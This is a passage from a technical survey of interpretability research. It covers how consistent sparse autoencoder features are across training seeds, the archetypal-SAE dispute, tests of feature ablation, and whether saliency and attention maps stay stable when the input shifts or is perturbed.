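The direction dₖ determines what a feature adds to the reconstructed vector. A separate vector, the k-th row of the encoder matrix W, determines which patches activate the feature and how strongly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) therefore ran the matching twice, once on the directions and once on the encoder rows. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Random directions in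 a space of several hundred dimensions have cosines near zero, so a cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, but it still allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Two of them shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The cosine similarities between paired features fell into two groups, high for features with a close counterpart and low for features paired with something unrelated.

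Even across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict well where the feature would be active. The feature paired with it in another SAE had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words.

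The overlap fell as the SAEs grew larger or used more features at a time, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of a network's vectors, not a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on another layer of Pythia-160M and reached an average matched cosine of about 0.80. Agreement depended strongly on how often a feature was active, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. When a language model compared written descriptions of paired features, it gave an average score of 8.3 out of 10 to pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 to those with the lowest cosines.

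These results conflict less than they seem to. An average cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features match, and it ignores the encoder rows, which Paulo and Belrose's stricter criterion includes. Song and colleagues also tried several training settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement, so their figures show what careful tuning can achieve.

### The disagreement over TopK SAEs

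The two papers contradict each other about which type of SAE is more consistent across seeds. Standard SAEs penalise the size of the code (the L1 penalty), and TopK SAEs keep only its K largest entries. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than standard SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found that they depended less on it.

Song and colleagues' theoretical argument for their result assumes that every vector is a sum of exactly K feature directions, that the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, and that no two different codes with K nonzero entries give the same vector. Under these assumptions, two SAEs trained on enough varied data must learn the same directions up to order and scale. This is a much stronger guarantee than the agreement up to a linear map that contrastive learning can offer. But the theorem uses K · C(m, K)² examples,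 where C(m, K) is the number of ways to choose K features out of m. This is already 940,800 for a toy problem with 16 features, three of them active. For an SAE with 16,384 features and dozens active at once, it is far more than any dataset contains.

TopK SAEs needed less data than the theorem requires, recovering the toy features almost perfectly (average cosine 0.97) from 50,000 examples. The number of features was a bigger problem. In another artificial dataset with 80 true features, SAEs that could learn 160 features recovered the true ones well (0.95) but agreed less with one another (0.77). Several learned directions could represent the same true feature, and each run kept different ones. Nobody knows how many true features DINOv2 has, or whether a true number exists.

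Two other papers support Paulo and Belrose's finding that standard SAEs agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs. On GPT-2, with about 60 features active at a time, Gerasimov and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) found that 81% of a standard SAE's features reappeared in at least 95% of retrained SAEs, compared with 52% for TopK. On DINOv2, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (*Archetypal SAE*, 2025) measured an average cosine similarity between matched features of 0.71 for standard SAEs and 0.54 for TopK. In both cases the standard SAE reconstructed the vectors less accurately, explaining 83% to 84% of their variance, compared with 89% to 90% for TopK.

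Features that are almost never active may explain part of the contradiction. The standard SAE in Song and colleagues' experiments had many of them, which lowered its average agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that brings inactive features back into use. A standard SAE's score can therefore depend on how its training treats features that hardly matter for reading a heat map.

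### Stable and unstable features

An average over all features is of limited use to someone who wants to interpret one of them. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's own chance of reappearing. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and chose one SAE as the reference. For feature i of this SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. With Xᵢ for this count, the estimate is

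p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

The estimated chance that a feature would reappear in another SAE averaged about 0.75, but most features were near one of the extremes. About 52% were "stable", with an estimate of at least 0.95, and about 10% were "unstable", with an estimate of at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of an estimate is at most about five percentage points. A researcher with only three SAEs learns much less, since a feature with a 75% chance of reappearing will be in both of the others only 56% of the time.

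Stable features carried most of what the SAE captured. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable or unstable features from the code, using four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more. In descriptions of the features written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% and 32% respectively. Unstable features mostly responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro". The visual equivalent is not obvious.

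A convincing description is not enough reason to trust a feature. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Many of the resulting features still received descriptions that predicted their activity well, but very few were stable.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. It was more effective to pool the features of several SAEs, remove duplicates, and start a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed the vectors about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

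### Why a subspace can recur when its directions do not

An unstable feature need not be noise. Suppose that a network represents the pose of a bird's head in a three-dimensional subspace. The SAE from run A describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Run B uses

b₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3, b₂ = (−1, 2, 2)/3, b₃ = (2, −1, 2)/3

These are also three perpendicular directions of length 1, and they span the same subspace. For example, (1, 0, 0) equals ⅔b₁ − ⅓b₂ + ⅔b₃. But no direction in run A has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in run B, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of the three features recurs. If certain axes gave shorter codes for the data, both runs would learn those axes, because the SAE is trained to keep codes short. If poses vary evenly in all directions, neither set of axes is better, and the starting weights determine which set a run learns.

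Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data that had 80 unrelated features and 20 that lay in one plane. The unrelated features reappeared in almost every SAE, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found the plane itself.

In GPT-2, the main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. This is evidence that the unstable features share a subspace, but that subspace is large. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable features spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Agreement on such a large subspace is a much weaker result than agreement on a small subspace for one property. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable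 feature arises in this way.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues wanted to make vision SAEs more consistent. In an ordinary SAE, a feature's direction can point anywhere, including where the network has no data. They instead required each direction to be close to a weighted average of real patch vectors. With one direction per row of D, their "relaxed archetypal" SAE uses

D = WC + Λ

C contains 32,000 representative patch vectors. The k-means algorithm finds them by grouping similar patches and averaging each group. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Λ allows a small deviation, limited in size by a constant δ. Training adjusts W and Λ but not C.

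On DINOv2, the average matched cosine over four runs rose from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, while variance explained stayed at about 89%. Fel and colleagues attributed the improvement to the constraint.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes this agreement to the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' implementation, k-means gives the same C in every run, and W starts as the identity matrix. Every run therefore begins with the same directions, and training only has to preserve their agreement. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random directions in each run.

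Brzozowski and Chung distinguish *stability*, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from *stabilization*, in which runs that start far apart move towards the same solution. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features. An SAE that always started from the same directions would be perfectly stable even if it never trained.

They tested their explanation with Fel and colleagues' public example, which uses DINOv2 patch vectors from photographs of rabbits. The table gives the distance between two runs (1 minus the average matched cosine) and the share of variance the SAE explained.

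| SAE trained on DINOv2 vectors | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Archetypal with the constraint removed, shared k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% |
| Ordinary TopK, shared k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The last two rows are identical because removing the constraint turns an archetypal SAE into an ordinary one with k-means initialization. The shared initialization alone produced the most agreement between runs. Adding the constraint reduced agreement and worsened reconstruction.

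This leaves open whether archetypal SAEs would converge from different starts. Brzozowski and Chung tested that only on Pythia-160M, where they measured each direction's distance to its nearest neighbour in the other run. Archetypal SAEs with random starts did converge, with the distance falling from about 0.88 to 0.35. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17 with the same amount of training, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence on this model.

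### The effect of uncentred vectors

Brzozowski and Chung also object to the way cosines behave when vectors are not centred. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a common mean μ and an individual part u, and that the individual parts have the same length and are perpendicular to μ and to one another. The cosine between any two vectors is then

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖u‖²)

Directions that stay near the data can have a cosine similarity above zero simply because they share the mean, even if they have nothing else in common. The average cosine among the k-means centres for DINOv2 was 0.298, and it dropped to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean.

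Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardisation step that would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public example or the accompanying software. The original large-scale runs may still have included it. The distances in the table are unaffected either way, because Brzozowski and Chung centred their data.

The rebuttal is convincing that the runs share a starting point, because this follows directly from how the method sets its initial directions. The DINOv2 experiment is small, with one class of images and one group of settings, and its SAEs explained far less variance than those in the original paper. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their other results, such as the finding that archetypal SAEs were better at separating the objects in artificial collages, are a separate matter. A fixed starting point lets a team keep its feature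 labels when it retrains an SAE, but the resulting agreement between runs is not evidence that the features would have appeared without it.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

All of these comparisons rely on directions, but two features can have nearly the same direction and still respond to different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared how removing a feature and removing its match each change a vision model's output.

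To remove feature i, Li subtracts its contribution zᵢdᵢ (scaled back to the model's own units) from every token in a layer and runs the remaining layers. Subtraction is only one way to remove a feature, but it has no strength to tune. Let δ be the resulting change in all the output tokens. Li then starts again from the intact model, removes the matched feature from the other SAE, and calls the change δ′. The output error is

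ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the first effect. A match that changes the output in exactly the right way but at half strength just passes.

Li trained five standard SAEs in each of three settings, using DINOv2 and SigLIP (a model trained to match images with texts). The SAEs learned from 4,000 photographs. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and compared each feature with its match in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The table shows the results on 500 other photographs. A "close match" is a pair with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the direction and the encoder row.

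| | DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Close matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Close matches that pass | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs | 50 of 640 | 211 of 640 | 368 of 640 |

A second set of 500 photographs gave almost the same numbers of passing pairs. Li chose the bound of 0.25, and changing it affects the shares but not the order of the settings. At layer 6, the share was 8% with a bound of 0.1 and 16% with a bound of 0.5. In the DINOv2 setting with 3,072 features, the corresponding shares were 61% and 75%.

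Almost no pairs passed in the control experiments. Li matched features to those in SAEs whose directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. In two settings, Li also used SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones, and one pair out of 5,120 passed. After the main results were known, Li added a control that exchanged the matches among trained features, and no pair passed.

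To check the method, Li copied each SAE, kept all its directions and moved the encoder rows to other features. Every feature then had a match with a cosine of exactly 1, but the match was active on the wrong tokens, and none of these pairs passed.

The differences between settings are hard to attribute to any one cause. In a fourth setting, which Li used to develop the test, 41% of the pairs passed on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features. The share was 70% with half as many features, and 12% on layer 6. But the layer 6 SAEs also used 552 features per token on average, compared with 76 in the SAEs with 3,072 features. Paulo and Belrose had found less agreement in language SAEs that were larger or had more features active at once. Training on only 4,000 photographs may also have lowered the shares.

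A feature in one SAE might be split across several in another, so Li also tried to reproduce each feature's contribution with up to eight features of the other SAE, or with a weighted sum of all of them. This added few passes. At layer 6, for example, the weighted sum raised the number of passes from 304 to 345. The result does not rule out a shared subspace, because removing a weighted mixture of single features is different from removing the whole subspace they span.

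### Why nearly identical directions are not enough

Li also calculated an error at the edited layer itself, before the rest of the model runs. Suppose that the first feature adds ztd to token t and its match adds z′td′, where both directions have length 1. The relative squared difference is

Σₜ‖z′ₜd′ − zₜd‖² / Σₜzₜ² = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the directions, r is the overall strength of the match relative to the first feature, and ρ is the cosine between the features' lists of activations over all tokens. The formula follows from expanding the square.

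Take two features of equal strength (r = 1) with almost the same direction (c = 0.96) and somewhat different activations (ρ = 0.80). The layer error is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.96 × 0.80 = 0.46

This is well above 0.25, although the directions are only 16 degrees apart. Making the directions identical would lower the error only to 0.40. At equal strength, the product cρ must be at least 0.875 to keep the error within 0.25.

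Strictly speaking, the pair in this example fails Li's prediction rule, which expects a pass when the layer error is at most 0.25. The rule is usually right. With a threshold that Li tuned slightly, to 0.246, it was wrong for 42, 27 and 28 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings on the second set of photographs. Exceptions include a DINOv2 pair with a layer error of 0.18 whose output error was 0.45 on a third, independent set of photographs. The rule takes 0.01 seconds per pair for layer 6, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test, which requires running the later layers.

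A rule that used only the two cosines, requiring at least 0.96 for the directions and 0.71 for the encoder rows, was wrong somewhat more often, for 65, 56 and 81 pairs. Comparing weights can therefore predict most outcomes if the directions nearly coincide. The common threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose, since 41% of the close matches at layer 6 failed the output test.

### Heat maps drawn from one SAE feature

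A heat map of an SAE feature plots its activation zₖ on each patch, so ρ is (apart from the [CLS] token) the cosine between two SAEs' heat maps for the same feature, taken over many images. Suppose each map marks ten patches of the kingfisher photograph with equal strength, and eight of those patches appear in both maps. Then ρ is 0.80 for this image. The other two patches might be on the bird's breast in one map and on the branch in the other. Someone who saw only the first map would have no reason to mention the branch, even though both maps explain the same frozen DINOv2 and the two directions may be almost identical.

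Because ρ pools many images, two maps with a high ρ can also agree on most photographs but mark completely different regions in a few.

It is also unclear whether a matched feature keeps its meaning across seeds. Li tried to name features after the objects they cover in annotated photographs, but more than nine in ten did not correspond to any annotated category, which left too few named features for a useful comparison.

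*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating SAE features as one valid decomposition among several. For a heat map, this could mean retraining the SAE a few times, finding the matching feature in each new SAE, and showing the maps for those features next to the original. The SAEs need independent starting points, or some of their agreement will come from how they were initialized.

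If the feature does not recur in another run, the original map can still be accurate. But a label such as "the beak feature" suggests that the feature is a natural unit of the network, and an SAE trained with another seed might divide the bird's head differently. When several unstable features share a subspace that does recur, one could instead map the length of each patch vector's projection onto that subspace. For the bird's head, runs A and B would produce the same map, which would show where the network represents the head's pose but not which pose.

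## Stability when the input changes

Comparisons across seeds retrain the network or the explainer but keep the photographs fixed. Changing the input can also change the map, and whether the map should change depends on what happens inside the model.

Some changes, such as storing pixel brightness on another scale, alter the input's numbers but nothing in the model after its first step. The map should then stay exactly the same. Small perturbations, such as faint noise or a slight rotation, usually don't change the predicted class. If the model still relies on the same evidence, the map should stay nearly the same or rotate with the image. If sketches replace the photographs, or someone cuts out the backgrounds, the model may have to rely on other evidence, and a faithful map should highlight that evidence instead. The features should still keep their meaning, so that a direction that represents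 beaks in photographs also represents beaks in drawings.

### A shift that the model cancels out

Take a model with two inputs, f(x) = w·x + b, where w = (2, −1) and b = 0. For x = (1, 1) the output is 2 − 1 = 1. Now suppose that someone re-encodes the data so that the second input is always 3 higher. The same example becomes (1, 4), and raising the bias to 3 compensates exactly:

2·1 − 1·4 + 3 = 1

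The gradient is (2, −1) for both models because it depends only on the weights. Input times gradient changes from (2, −1) in the old encoding to (2, −4) in the new one. The first input therefore seems to matter twice as much as the second in the old encoding and half as much in the new one, although the two models give the same output on every example.

Kindermans and colleagues built such pairs from an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. To offset a shift m in the input, they changed each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m, which keeps all later activations the same.

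Gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps were identical for the two networks. Input times gradient and a basic form of LRP gave different maps, as did Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline, which is a black image on one scale and a white image on the other. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value changes with the scale.

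This baseline failed too when the shift was a checkered pattern. Kindermans and colleagues then worked backwards from a hand-drawn cat. To make input times gradient produce a chosen picture s for an image x, one needs the shift

m = s / (∂f/∂x) − x

calculated separately for each pixel. They limited the shift to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, and several methods then displayed a cat as the explanation for a digit. The exception among the attribution methods was PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the covariance of the data. Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance.

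Passing this test is weak evidence in a method's favour. Guided Backpropagation passed even though its maps hardly depend on the network's weights. Attention maps would also pass, because the bias of the linear layer that turns patches into tokens can absorb the shift, leaving the tokens and attention weights unchanged.

### The reference point as part of the question

One defense of the methods that failed the test is that their baseline should have shifted with the data. Integrated Gradients measures contributions relative to a baseline, and re-encoding the data changes what a baseline of zeros means. In the example with two inputs, the point (0, 0) becomes (0, 3) in the new encoding. If (0, 3) is used as the new baseline, the difference between input and baseline is (1, 1) in both encodings, so the attributions are (2, −1) in both. Similarly, Integrated Gradients would have passed the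 test with the checkered shift if the checkered pattern had been added to the original black baseline image.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) formalises this as Affine Scale Invariance, under which rescaling or shifting an input, its baseline and the model together must not change the attributions. Both that paper and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) use the example of a model built for Fahrenheit and then adapted to Celsius. Zero degrees is a different temperature on each scale, so comparing today's weather with zero means something different in each.

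*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) makes a more general argument about Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a model's output among its inputs. Its example is a model that recommends a job applicant to a moving company if and only if the applicant is male. In the data, 90% of applicants are male, so the average recommendation is 0.9, and being male adds 0.1 to bring a man's score to 1. Compared with an imaginary population that is half male, being male adds 0.5. Two existing methods, KernelSHAP and IME, give these two answers for the same model and the same man. Both answers are correct, but each uses a different reference r in the question "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?" (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020).

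The reply works for Integrated Gradients, but only if the user knows how the data were encoded. Input times gradient always uses zero as its reference, and the user can't change it. Many vision models subtract ImageNet's average colour from every picture, so zero represents a dull grey, and both a black crow and a white sky can score highly just for differing from it. Someone who reads the map as a comparison with a black image will misunderstand it.

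### Small perturbations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) showed that input changes too small to see could drastically alter attribution maps without changing the predicted label. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured how quickly an explanation changes as the input changes and found that nearby inputs could have very different explanations. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions both results.

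The likely cause is curvature. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives a bound for a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function. The gradient is H′(w·x)w, so only the factor H′ varies with the input, and

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

The gradient map is stable if the function's gradient changes slowly. A ReLU has no limit on how quickly its gradient can change, because it has a sharp corner at its threshold. The gradient is zero just below the threshold and w just above it, although the output is nearly the same.

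If curvature is the problem, training could reduce it. The paper compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block in small convolutional networks. Adversarial training alters each training image, within a small limit, in the way that raises the loss most. The smoothing block blurs the activations of an early layer with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels and adds the result back to the original activations.

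The table lists gradient map results in the order ordinary, adversarial, and adversarial with smoothing. Sparsity runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean fewer pixels carry most of the score. Output-side instability compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores, so lower is better.

| Images | Sparsity | Output-side instability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 89.9%, 79.9%, 80.3% |
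| CIFAR-10 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 90.9%, 80.5%, 80.8% |
| Imagenette | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 | 96.3%, 70.8%, 66.6% |

With noise added to the images, adversarial training kept the maps more similar to the originals, and smoothing helped further. But adversarial training worsened output-side stability on all three datasets. Smoothing recovered most of the loss on clothing and Imagenette and almost none on CIFAR-10, and it never matched ordinary training. The type of filter also matters. Switching to a mean filter gave better stability than ordinary training on Imagenette (2.52) but worse stability than no smoothing on CIFAR-10 (2.59).

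Adversarial training can improve one of these kinds of stability while worsening the other because it also makes the class scores more stable. Suppose noise changes an ordinary model's map by 10% and its scores by 5%, a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 6% and 2%, the map is more stable under noise, but the ratio rises to 3. The smaller change in scores could account for some of the measured trade-off.

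Sixty-five graduate students also rated, from 1 to 5, how much each map made them trust the model's classification. The average rating was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. The two models they trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate on clothing and CIFAR-10 images, the two kinds the students saw. A clean, stable map can therefore lead people to put more trust in a less accurate classifier.

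### COSE

A test that only rewards stability favours maps that never change. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, therefore combine two scores, both based on the similarity index SSIM. Consistency is the average similarity between the maps before and after a transformation that leaves the predicted class the same. If the transformation moves the image, as a flip or a rotation does, they reverse it on the map before comparing. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over cases in which the predicted class changes, either because of the transformation or because the second map comes from an earlier stage of the network's training. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

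COSE = 2 · consistency · sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A map that is the same for every image and every network has perfect consistency but no sensitivity, so its COSE is 0. Pure noise also scores close to 0, for the opposite reason. This is an advantage over the original randomisation test, in which noise did well. (COSE does not cover the differences between maps from different training seeds.)

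Daroya and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on five datasets, using networks trained on the same transformations, such as flips, rotations, blurring and changes in brightness. Grad-CAM had the highest average score (64.7%), followed by a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses blurred images (63.2%) and ordinary Integrated Gradients (61.3%). On average, every method scored higher on transformers than on convolutional networks.

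Several of the networks were pre-trained with self-supervised methods, including DINO, iBOT and MoCo v3. Daroya and colleagues expected self-supervised transformers to produce better maps than supervised ones but found no significant difference. However, they had first fine-tuned all the networks on labelled images, which may have removed differences that existed after pre-training. The result is therefore weak evidence about maps drawn from frozen DINO features.

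COSE also uses the predicted class as a proxy for the model's reasons. In one of Daroya and colleagues' examples, a network mistakes a transformed picture of a flamingo for an ibis and the Grad-CAM map shifts, which counts in Grad-CAM's favour. But a network could identify both birds by their bills, in which case the correct map would not move. Grad-CAM scored only 44.0% with a ResNet-50 on a dataset of 200 bird species. Daroya and colleagues suggest that its broad regions miss fine details, but the low score may also be partly due to similar species differing in the same places, which could make their maps overlap.

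Jiao and colleagues point out that a model may give the same answer for a flipped image while relying on a different region, and that a faithful map should show this. COSE would give such a map a lower score because it changed.

Jiao and colleagues try to make the model itself more consistent. For each training image, they search for the regions that best support the prediction, adding one at a time until these regions alone give the class a score of 0.7. They then train the model so that the same search on a flipped image selects the mirrored regions in the same order. On 100 ImageNet classes, this raised a vision transformer's attribution stability from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered its accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. Earlier methods aligned Grad-CAM maps, but Jiao and colleagues use the search because, if such maps are not faithful, a model can learn to produce matching maps without relying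 on matching evidence.

### Removing the object or the background

A larger change to the input can show what a model's features depend on. Cadet, Aloufi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Background/Foreground Removal*, used a segmentation model to split each picture into the labelled object and everything else. They also made versions that kept only a circle in the centre or only the border around it, then measured how well linear probes on frozen features classified each version. The table gives the accuracy on Caltech101, which has about 100 kinds of object, with each class weighted equally.

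| Model | Original | Object only | Background only | Border only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93% | 89% | 75% | 62% |
| SwAV | 91% | 87% | 72% | 55% |
| VICReg | 92% | 88% | 73% | 56% |
| DINOv2 | 97% | 96% | 89% | 83% |
| MAE | 69% | 71% | 37% | 25% |

DINOv2's features lost almost no accuracy when the background was removed, so they represent the object well without its surroundings. But a probe could also classify 89% of the pictures correctly from the background alone. Cadet and colleagues suggest that this is because backgrounds within a class are too alike. Another possible reason is that cutting out an object leaves its outline, which a probe could use to recognise the class. The border version has no such outline, and DINOv2 still reached 83% on it, although parts of large objects may extend beyond the circle.

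A map that highlights the river next to a kingfisher could therefore be correct, even for a very good model. The experiment cannot show whether a probe trained on whole photographs would use the river, because each version of the pictures seems to have had its own probe. The models also differ in more than training method. DINOv2 was the giant version, while the supervised, SwAV and VICReg models were much smaller convolutional networks.

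MAE responded differently to the masking, and its vectors strongly reflect the missing pixels. On another dataset, CIFAR-100, Cadet and colleagues looked up each image's nearest neighbours among the vectors for all the versions. With MAE, more than 80% of the neighbours came from the same version, so object-only images were mostly close to other object-only images. With DINOv2 and the supervised model, the figure was only about 40% for the original and object-only images. A user who masks part of an image to test an MAE model may therefore be measuring its response to the mask as well as to the loss of the object.

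### SAE features on unfamiliar images

SAEs learn their features from a particular set of images, such as photographs. If the vectors for sketches lie in a different part of the layer's space, features learned from photographs may not describe them.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on DINOv2's [CLS] vectors for ImageNet photographs. They then trained one linear classifier on the original vectors and another on the SAE codes, and tested both on other image collections.

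| Test images | DINOv2 vectors | SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 58.2% | 61.8% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, sculptures) | 75.2% | 66.3% |

The drop of almost nine points on ImageNet-R is larger than any of the improvements, which Olson and colleagues emphasise. The SAE codes improved results on two of the four shifted datasets with CLIP and worsened them on all four with a ResNet.

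These accuracies depend on thousands of features together. A feature that responds to beaks in photographs could respond to any pointed line in a drawing, and the classifier might still get most drawings right. Testing for this would require comparing what activates the feature in photographs with what activates it in drawings.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose a geometric reason for SAEs to fail. They define a layer's active subspace as the r directions that capture the most of its vectors' average squared length. When the inputs change, this subspace can rotate away from the one that the SAE's dictionary covers. Let Π_new and Π_dict be the projections onto the two subspaces, and let Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖ be the distance between them. Lim and colleagues prove that the extra error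 from using the old subspace satisfies

(γ/2)Δ² ≤ extra error ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2)Δ²

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest average squared lengths of the new data along its principal directions, and γ is the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th largest.

For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions and the dictionary covers only one direction. On sketches, the layer's vectors have an average squared length of 10 along their main direction and 1 across it, and the main direction is 30 degrees from the dictionary's. The best single direction would miss 1 of the total 11, or 9%. The dictionary's direction misses 10 · sin²30° + 1 · cos²30° = 3.25, or 30%.

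Lim and colleagues repair a dictionary by rotating it onto the new subspace and then refitting its directions, using only unlabelled examples. On several language models, the repaired dictionaries matched or outperformed retrained ones in tests of causal faithfulness. The repair doesn't change the encoder, so every feature keeps its old activations, and a heat map of those activations would look the same before and after. If a beak feature marks the wrong strokes in a sketch, it will still mark them after the repair. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that preserving a feature's activations does not guarantee that its meaning stays the same.

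### Copying attention without copying features

A related question is whether a model with good attention maps also copes well with unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues had shown that a vision transformer trained to copy a self-supervised teacher's attention is nearly as accurate as a fine-tuned copy of the teacher, but handles images from a shifted distribution less well. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) examined why.

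The teacher was a small MAE model trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Ponnock trained classifiers of the same size in three ways, with three seeds each. Some started from the teacher's weights and were free to change them (fine-tuning). Others started from random weights and learned from labels alone. The attention-transfer students also started from random weights, but their loss had an extra term for the difference between their attention and the teacher's, in every layer and head:

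KL = Σⱼ tⱼ log(tⱼ / sⱼ)

where tⱼ and sⱼ are the weights that teacher and student place on token j. This is zero if the two agree. The extra term fixes where each token gets its information. It doesn't fix the value vectors, which determine what information the token gets, so these students had to learn their own features.

The students copied the teacher's attention almost perfectly, differing from it on new images by an average of 0.017 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The difference was 1.65 nats for the fine-tuned models, even though they started as exact copies of the teacher, and 2.15 nats for the models trained on labels alone.

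Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones, averaged over the same four shifted collections that Olson and colleagues used. A rule stopped training once accuracy seemed to level off. Under this rule, the fine-tuned models were ahead for every seed, but the gap's size depended on when each attention-transfer student had stopped training. Ponnock then reran these students for the full 300 epochs.

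| Seed | Student stopped at epoch | Robustness gap when stopped | Gap after 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 220 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 290 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

Two of the three gaps ended below 0.01, the threshold Ponnock had set in advance. Comparing the models at equal accuracy gave similar results. The attention hardly changed. In the run with seed 0, the similarity between different tokens' attention had settled by epoch 24, while the robustness score rose from 0.437 at the early stop to 0.490 at the end. Two models can therefore have nearly the same attention maps but differ considerably in how they handle unfamiliar images.

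### Changing the attention directly

Ponnock also tested whether robustness depends on attention redundancy, the degree to which different tokens attend to the same places. Redundancy was 0.468 in the attention-transfer students and 0.513 in the fine-tuned models. A penalty during training lowered the students' redundancy by up to 0.025, about half the difference between the two groups. At matched accuracy, the average change in robustness stayed within one percentage point at all four penalty strengths and showed no trend.

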